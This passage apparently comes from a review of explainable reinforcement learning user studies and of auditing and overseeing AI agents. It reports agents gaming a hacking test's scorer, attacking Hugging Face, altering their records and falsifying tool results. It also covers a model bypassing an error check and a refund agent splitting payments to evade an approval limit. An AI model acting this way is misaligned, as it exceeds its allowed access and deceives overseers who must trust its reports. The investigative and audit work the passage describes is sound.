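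People rated the causal explanations higher than the template for satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail. They did not report significantly better understanding, even though their predictions were better.

The ratings of trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to promote trust. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent played badly, more trust would have been a mistake. They did not compare trust with the agent's performance, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped people match their trust to how well the agent played.

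*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which shows how much of each type of reward the agent expects. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack an object in one of four parts of a map. At 14 decision points, 124 people with no background in AI predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. Each group also saw saliency maps, reward-decomposition bars, both or neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

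People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But at three decision points they made the worst predictions, while the group with no explanations made the best. One person without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything on the screen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

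Explanations also helped little when the agent's choice was very easy to predict or very strange. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted the choice correctly. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

The reward bars revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's play. The agent predicted penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these predictions while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. After training, it appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option, so the fault was mostly in its predictions. Only eight people pointed out the fault. All of them had seen reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent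 behaved differently when close to death, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Each used one small agent with four actions, and later studies have tested other kinds of understanding.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers gave 100 people explanations of these agents and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

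| Explanation | Goal identified correctly |
|---|---:|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecast was clearly useful only for the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs alone.

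When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map helps only if the reader and the network agree on which features matter for a goal. This fits an earlier finding by Atrey and colleagues that people read strategies into these maps without testing them.

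Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. More confident people were more often right with the videos but less often right with the sentences about the next action. People's ratings of how well they understood each kind of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. An engineer who chose an explanation method based on such ratings could easily pick one that makes users confident in wrong answers.

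None of the four methods needs a hand-written model of Ms Pac-Man, so all four are fairly transferable, but the best and the worst still differed by 30 percentage points. The video may have done best because it showed a series of actions, which reveals more about a goal than a single action does.

### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find out why an agent had failed. The agent had a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second network on the same records in reverse order to predict what the world looked like before an action. This second network can generate an image of the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen the right action. The method requires no hand-written vocabulary, but it suits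 only agents that learn a world model, and engineers must retrain the network for each environment.

Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game, using fictional recipes with ingredients such as lava. The surroundings never changed during training, but afterwards the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy people watched the agents fail, then picked one of four objects as the cause and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

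| Change to the surroundings | Correct cause, with generated images | Correct cause, without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is good evidence that the images helped people find faults. People who saw them also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others.

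The hardest failure to diagnose was caused by the absence of an object the agent didn't need. Knowing the recipe would not have led anyone to suspect that object, and an engineer drawing a causal graph of coffee-making would probably have left it out. Here an explanation learned from the agent's own experience had an advantage over one based on the task, although 73% of the people who saw the generated images still missed the cause.

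The images also raised satisfaction and trust (p ≈ 0.034 for trust). But Singh and colleagues had deliberately made the agents brittle, and the agents failed in all four scenarios. If people were rating the agents, the explanations increased trust that the agents' performance did not justify.

Some participants may have been rating the error reports, which had been useful to them, rather than the agents. The trust questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", and the satisfaction questions were about the reports. The trust ratings in the CausalXRL study are ambiguous in the same way, because Zhang and colleagues treated it as a sign of trust when participants agreed that the explanations matched the agents' strategies. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking about the agent and the explanation separately.

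### Explaining teams and unsafe agents

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams in which each agent acts on its own observations. They summarised a team's behaviour in a diagram that shows which agents complete each task and which tasks must come first. For comparison, they adapted an earlier single-agent method, which produced a separate graph for each agent.

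Twenty people used both kinds of summary. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They learned their results before rating the summaries, yet they rated the new diagrams significantly higher only for completeness. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The new method separates conditions that must hold from conditions that may need to hold. The comparison method applies Hayes and Shah's approach to each agent and merges the results. People answered more questions correctly with the new explanations and rated them higher on all seven scales, including trust. Both methods describe the agents' tasks in similar terms, so the gain probably came from representing cooperation and uncertainty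 rather than from a richer vocabulary.

Boggess and colleagues generated explanations in four environments, but this second study used only a search-and-rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks. In their largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when agents do a task contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones. The method transferred to the warehouse, but a worker there would probably learn little from that explanation.

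An earlier study, *xSRL*, tested explanations of agents under attack. Its 270 participants, in nine groups of 30, saw an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced it to take bad actions. Some groups saw local explanations, which gave the expected reward and risk at particular moments. Others saw a global explanation, which was a graph of the agent's overall behaviour with states described in English. The remaining groups saw both. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

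| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---:|---:|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The researchers conclude that combining explanations works best, but for unsafe agents the combination was no better than the graph alone. For agents with a safety mechanism, its lead was ten correct answers out of 270, which could easily be due to chance.

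Participants also tried to pick the safer of two agents. In the comparison involving one safety mechanism, 12 of 30 people chose correctly with local explanations, 25 with the graph and 21 with both. The groups are too small to show that adding local explanations to the graph did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

### Carrying understanding from one system to another

A worker who moves from a hospital to a warehouse brings what she learned about the hospital's robot to her work with the warehouse's robot. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied how people carry their understanding from one system to a related one in *Transferable XAI*. The systems in their study predicted numbers, such as a patient's risk of diabetes or heart disease, but did not take actions as agents do.

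A surrogate model explains each prediction as a weighted sum of attributes, such as age and blood sugar. If $w_O$ is the list of weights for the original system and $w_T$ the list for the new one, a transferable explanation shows how to turn the old weights into the new ones:

$$w_T = A\,w_O + b.$$

The matrix $A$ scales or combines the old weights, and $b$ adds fixed amounts. To go from one disease to another, Wang and colleagues set $b$ to zero and use one scale factor per attribute. In their example, body mass index (BMI) matters about equally for both diseases. Age matters 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and the effect of blood sugar is reversed and 5.1 times smaller. If the diabetes weights for BMI, age and blood sugar were 1, 0.5 and 5.1 (invented figures), the heart disease weights would be

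$$w_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -\tfrac{1}{5.1} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \\ 5.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a patient who is 4 BMI units, 10 years and 1 unit of blood sugar above average, the diabetes score is 4 + 5 + 5.1 = 14.1 points above average, and the heart disease score is 4 + 8 − 1 = 11 points above average. A user who kept using the diabetes weights for heart disease would wrongly expect 14.1.

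The formula also covers a change of attributes. Suppose the new system uses weight and height instead of BMI. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, an extra kilogram raises BMI by about 0.35 and an extra centimetre lowers it by about 0.28, so a weight of 1 on BMI becomes roughly 0.35 per kilogram and −0.28 per centimetre. If a system only treats two groups of cases differently, such as small and large houses, $A$ keeps the old weights unchanged and $b$ adds the differences.

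Training also penalises changes to the weights, so that users have fewer differences to remember. When the penalty is strong, the explanation may leave out small but real differences.

#### What people carried over

Wang and colleagues first asked 16 students to think aloud as they worked with two systems. Students who had no explanation of the second system tended to apply the first system's weights to it. One did mental arithmetic with the old weights, although the new system used different ones. In a similar exercise with 14 students, the attributes changed between systems. One student copied weights from the same positions in the old table, even for attributes the two systems did not share.

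The main study of transfer between tasks had 400 participants. Some worked on the two diseases and others on two sizes of air pollution particle. For the second system, each person received no explanation, the first system's weights, the second system's weights, or a transferable explanation showing how the weights changed.

In the air pollution task, people with transferable explanations estimated the second system's explained output most accurately. They recalled its weights no better than people with other explanations. Across the study, they best understood how much each weight differed between the systems. In the health task, people found no type of explanation significantly more helpful than another. Some students in the smaller study had preferred separate explanations because they were easier to understand.

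The accuracy measure compared people's estimates with the surrogate's output, not the neural network's, so it shows how well people learned the explanation. Whether they also learned how the network behaves depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

### Direct comparisons of the two kinds of explanation

The StarCraft II study comes closest to comparing domain-specific and transferable explanations directly. Two groups saw the same agent, one with a causal graph written for the game and the other with a template that Khan and colleagues had designed for use in any domain. The graph raised the average score by about two points out of 16, or roughly one more correct prediction out of eight. However, the template also named variables from the game, and the graph also showed the agent's goals. The result supports adding causal structure to an explanation, but it doesn't show that domain-specific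 explanations are better in general.

Both explanations in the study by Anderson and colleagues, reward bars and saliency maps, were partly domain-specific, so the study doesn't give another clear comparison of domain-specific and transferable methods. People have to write the reward types for each game. Saliency maps usually need no such work, but the ones in this study also relied on knowledge of the game. Instead of blurring pixels, the software removed the tank, turned a friend into an enemy or changed a fort into a city, and measured how the agent's estimates changed. The main tests also compared people who saw each kind of explanation with people who didn't, rather than comparing reward bars directly with saliency maps.

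The other studies differ too much to settle the question. People found the cause of 64.9% of failures with generated images and identified 53.0% of goals with videos, but the agents, questions and numbers of possible answers were different. None of these agent studies had people learn about an agent in one environment and then work with an agent in another, so they can't show whether domain-specific or transferable explanations lead to better calibrated trust.

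### Familiar formats and misplaced trust

A transferable method can make every agent's explanations look alike, which saves users from learning a new format but could also lead them to trust an explanation too much. This is an inference, since none of these agent studies tests it.

Suppose the robot company uses the same screen in the hospital and the warehouse, with a map and a sentence giving the reason for each route. The explanations let hospital staff predict the robot's route 90% of the time, but warehouse staff can do so only 60% of the time, because the program confuses forklifts with parked trolleys. The sentences read equally well in both places, so a worker who has moved from the hospital to the warehouse may still expect to be right 90% of the time.

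One student copied weights by their position in a table, which shows that a familiar layout can encourage this kind of mistake, at least with predictors. But a familiar layout could also help people notice what is different, because only the content changes. Trust ratings were higher for agents that had just failed. This suggests that a useful explanation might raise trust for the wrong reason.

To test whether a familiar explanation format causes misplaced trust, researchers could teach people to use a hospital robot's explanations and then have them work with a warehouse robot whose explanations are less accurate. Half would see the warehouse robot's explanations in the format they learned, and half in a new one. If familiarity causes misplaced trust, the first group should rely on the warehouse robot more often when its explanation is wrong.

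Another group could see the familiar format with a note about what has changed, such as "Crowds affect the route half as much here, and forklifts affect it most." This would apply Wang and colleagues' idea to an agent, although their formula could produce the note directly only if a set of weights described the robot's choices well.

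## Choosing explanations for auditing and live oversight

Some people need explanations to decide whether to stop an agent, repair it or keep using it. An operator watches an agent at work and may have to take over within seconds. An investigator reconstructs one past incident. An auditor compares many agents, often for a regulator or a customer, and judges whether each is fit for use.

| User | What they must learn | Time available | Explanation that suits them |
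|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the agent will do next, and whether it can cope | Seconds | A few facts in the terms of the task, after training on the agent's weak spots |
| Investigator | What caused one incident | Days to months | The full record, knowledge of the task, and reruns with one thing changed |
| Auditor | How often each agent fails, and in what way | Weeks | The same general measures for every agent, then rules specific to each deployment |

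### What an operator needs to see

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sets out what an agent should show its operator. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), it has three levels, which support a person's ability to perceive a situation, understand it and predict what comes next. For the hospital robot, they might look like this:

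- Level 1, the agent's current state, goals and plans: "Taking medicine to ward 4 by the long corridor. Battery at 35%."
- Level 2, its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "The short corridor is crowded."
- Level 3, the outcomes it projects and how certain they are: "Arriving in 6 minutes, with a 10% chance of being late."

Sado and colleagues class the model as domain-specific, but an engineer could reuse its three levels for a warehouse robot and change only the content. An explanation that follows the levels can still give a false reason for the agent's action, and an operator with a few seconds to act is unlikely to notice.

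The 2018 review describes several experiments with simulated military agents. In one, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. When the robot's display covered all three levels instead of only the first two, people understood its reasons better, predicted its future state better and trusted it more, and their workload did not rise. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit. In two studies of a program that planned routes for unmanned vehicles, however, people made the best decisions with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. In one of these studies, they were also best at accepting the program's good plans and rejecting its bad ones when they used that display.

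More detail can also lead to worse choices. A program called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. One version gave only the recommendation, and another added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third also gave the age of the information ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). When people knew nothing about the alternative route, the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age removed the benefit, perhaps because people found the age ambiguous. People reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse choices.

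Reasons also take time to read. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Fuller displays improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their mental workload, but the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The researchers therefore urge caution in time-critical applications. It might be sensible for the hospital robot to keep the plan and expected outcome on its main screen and show the reasons on request.

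### Preparing an operator to take over

Another option is to explain the agent before it starts work. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) do this by showing a person a summary of the agent's behaviour. They argue that it may not be feasible to explain each state as it occurs and expect the person to decide immediately whether to intervene.

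In their setup, a person can take over from the agent at any step and act for the next $h$ steps, at a cost $c$. If she expects to take over only once, it is worth doing so in state $s$ when

$$V^{\text{human},h}(s) - c > V^{\text{agent}}(s).$$

Here $V^{\text{agent}}(s)$ is the expected total reward if the agent carries on, and $V^{\text{human},h}(s)$ is the expected total if the person acts for $h$ steps and then hands control back. Suppose each takeover subtracts 5 from the reward. Near a spill on the floor, the expected total might be 40 if the robot carries on and 60 if a nurse takes over, so taking over gains 15. In an empty corridor the values might be 70 and 72, so taking over loses 3. The nurse does not know these numbers, but she can learn where the robot performs badly.

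Menkes and colleagues choose the summary by testing how much a program can learn from it. They train a classifier $f$ on the few recorded runs in a candidate summary $S$, then measure how well it predicts the agent's actions in a separate set of runs $\tilde{D}$:

$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde{D}} \log P_f(a\,|\,s).$$

There are too many possible summaries to try them all, so a genetic algorithm combines parts of the best ones and tests the results.

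The evaluation involved 160 people and a simulated car on a four-lane road. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only braked. Each participant saw a five-run summary with either a high or a low score. From each pair of paused scenes, they then chose the one in which they would take control. People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

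The result is encouraging but limited. Every participant saw a summary, so the study does not show how people would have done without one. Participants also chose between paused scenes, which is easier than watching a moving car and deciding when to act. Because the score averages over recorded states, a summary can score well by covering common situations even if they are harmless. Menkes and colleagues point out this weakness in other summaries, noting that a driver has no reason to intervene when a car changes lanes needlessly on an empty road. They propose another score that favours situations with uncertain outcomes, but did not test it with users.

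In an earlier pilot study, people tended to match summaries that contained a collision with other collision scenes, regardless of how the car changed speed or lanes. If a robot's training video included one memorable crash, nurses might watch for crashes and overlook the robot's ordinary faults.

### Reconstructing one incident

An investigator has more time than a live overseer and usually a much larger record to examine. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI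 models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers searched them for the actions that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because individual transcripts had gaps, the dataset captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

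Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. They had it tag every motive it found in the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the test's scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

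#### Why the scorer mattered

The scorer was the software that decided whether an agent had passed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and many agents concluded that their target was one of these. These agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without completing the task. Someone who knew only this would expect them to submit the answers and stop.

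The agents kept going because they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts. This false belief explains why they still wanted to learn about the scorer after they had the answers, and why some of them tried to alter their own records.

With a general rubric, the investigators could have correctly reported that these agents had departed from their instructions, but not why. To explain that, they needed to know how the test worked, how OpenAI had configured it, and what the agents believed about it. The explanation also affects the choice of remedy. If the agents were mainly trying to get the solutions, hiding the solutions better might have helped, but it would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer.

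The false belief does not make the attack an innocent mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI models, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but rarely stopped as a result.

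#### How strong the evidence is

The account of the agents' motives relies on what the agents wrote and on an analysis model's reading of it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail. They caught the analysis model inventing differences between two datasets and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The model was also one of those involved in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

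At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a subtle falsification would have been harder to spot. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent cannot change.

The most direct test of the explanation would be to tell the agents that the scorer does not read transcripts and see whether they still try to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

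*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a smaller case in which researchers could run such tests. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model, to add an automatic error check to some software and save its changes. The software already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, often writing that fixing them would be a lot of work.

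The researchers then tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. It bypassed the check less often when they reduced the number of errors, and it never said that the errors should stay when they described the situation as someone else's. Both results suggest that it was avoiding work. They also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrower review after bypassing the check. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledged that it might have recognised the test.

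Such experiments require the right records. The essay lists the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum, though even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. The experiments also take time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants full inquiries to cover the training that produced a behaviour as well, and that METR acknowledges one could take weeks or months.

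### Comparing many agents

An auditor who compares the customer-service agents of ten firms needs a common measure. If one firm counts every unnecessary tool call as an error and another counts only wrong refunds, their error rates cannot show which agent is better. Different criteria can give very different figures even for the same records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their transcripts according to a strict classifier, compared with around 50% in earlier estimates that used looser criteria.

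The agents' tasks also have to be comparable. Suppose two agents each fail on 2% of simple requests and 20% of difficult ones. If 10% of the first agent's requests are difficult, its overall failure rate is 3.8%. If 50% of the second agent's are, its rate is 11%. The second agent looks almost three times as bad, although the two are equally good at each kind of request. The auditor should therefore report results for each kind separately.

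A measure used across several deployments can only cover what they share. Chaduvula and colleagues note that the predefined metrics in DeepEval, an agent-testing tool, may not transfer cleanly between tasks and domains. These include the quality of an agent's plan and the number of steps it takes. Another tool, LangSmith, can compare a run with a reference answer, but this can penalise an agent that reaches the right result in a different way. Neither approach will show that an agent broke a rule specific to one firm unless someone supplies the rule.

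### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a shop's customer-service agent handled 10,000 requests in a month. The shop requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an address, refuse refunds more than 30 days after delivery, and get a supervisor's approval before refunding more than $200 on one order.

The auditor begins with a general screen, in which a language model checks every run against the rubrics she uses for all firms. It flags 500 runs (5%). She reads 100 of these and confirms a fault in 62, which suggests that about 310 of the 500 have faults. She can compare these results with those of other shops if she used the same model as the judge and reports each kind of request separately.

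She then writes the shop's own rules as code and applies them to all 10,000 records:

| Rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---:|
| Confirm identity before an address change | 12 |
| No refund after 30 days | 7 |
| Approval for refunds above $200 per order | 141 |
| **Total** | **160** |

The general screen had flagged only 8 of these 160 runs (5%), the same rate as for all runs, so it did not help find violations of the shop's rules. In most of the refund cases, the tool calls were valid, the customer got the money, and the agent kept track of the order throughout.

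The auditor nearly missed most of the refund violations too. Her first version of the rule compared each payment with the $200 limit and found only 8 cases. In the other 133, the agent had split the refund, for example by paying $150 and then $110 on a $260 order. She found these after a supervisor explained that the limit applied to the whole order, and she changed the rule to add up the payments on each order.

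There are 9,348 runs that neither check flagged. She reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no faults. To work out how many faults could remain, she solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives a fault rate $p$ of about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. There could still be about 93 faulty runs that both checks missed.

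Finally, she looks for the cause of the split refunds. The refund tool rejects large payments with the message "Amount exceeds 200", and the agent often writes in its reasoning that the payment system cannot handle more than $200 at once. The agent may have mistaken a rule about approval for a technical limit. She replays 50 of the runs in a test copy of the shop's system. The agent splits the refund in 46 of them with the original message, and in 3 when she changes the message to "Refunds above $200 per order need a supervisor's approval".

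This is good evidence that the unclear message caused most of the violations, and the shop can reword it in a few minutes. If the agent had kept splitting refunds after reading the clearer message, the shop would have needed to make the refund tool add up payments and block the excess.

The auditor can reuse the general screen in other audits, but the coded rules apply only to this shop. Without those rules, though, her report would have left out 152 of the 160 violations.

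### What laws and aviation guidance require

The European Union's AI Act contains duties for all these users, as well as for people affected by a decision. Three of its articles concern the design of high-risk AI systems:

- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which helps investigators and auditors.
- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
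- Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also warns about the tendency to rely on a system too much.

Article 86 gives certain people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it, but only if the decision relied on a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant, for example, would need to know what counted against her, and a log of tool calls would be little use to her.

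An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three articles, but it covers only systems used for the listed purposes, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

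Illinois's SB 315 regulates a different group, the large developers of the most advanced AI models, and requires each of them to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. California and New York have similar laws but do not require such audits, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections start earlier, with Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) giving 1 January 2027 as the date for whistleblower protections and disclosure to the state.

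In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether a developer has the required framework and follows it. The auditor might examine how the developer investigates incidents, but would not necessarily have to explain any particular agent's behaviour. The law also would not require an audit of a shop that only uses a developer's model to handle refunds.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations. For pilots and controllers, it asks companies to ensure that explanations are valid, to match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and to consider urgency when deciding when to show them. A pilot who has seconds to avoid another aircraft might see only the recommended manoeuvre,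 while the system records the data that an investigator would need later.

The two laws and the aviation guidance do not prescribe an explanation method. A company could use a hand-written plan library, a behaviour summary or a probe, as long as it met the relevant duties. The AI Act also sets no minimum fidelity for explanations, so providing an explanation does not show that it is accurate.
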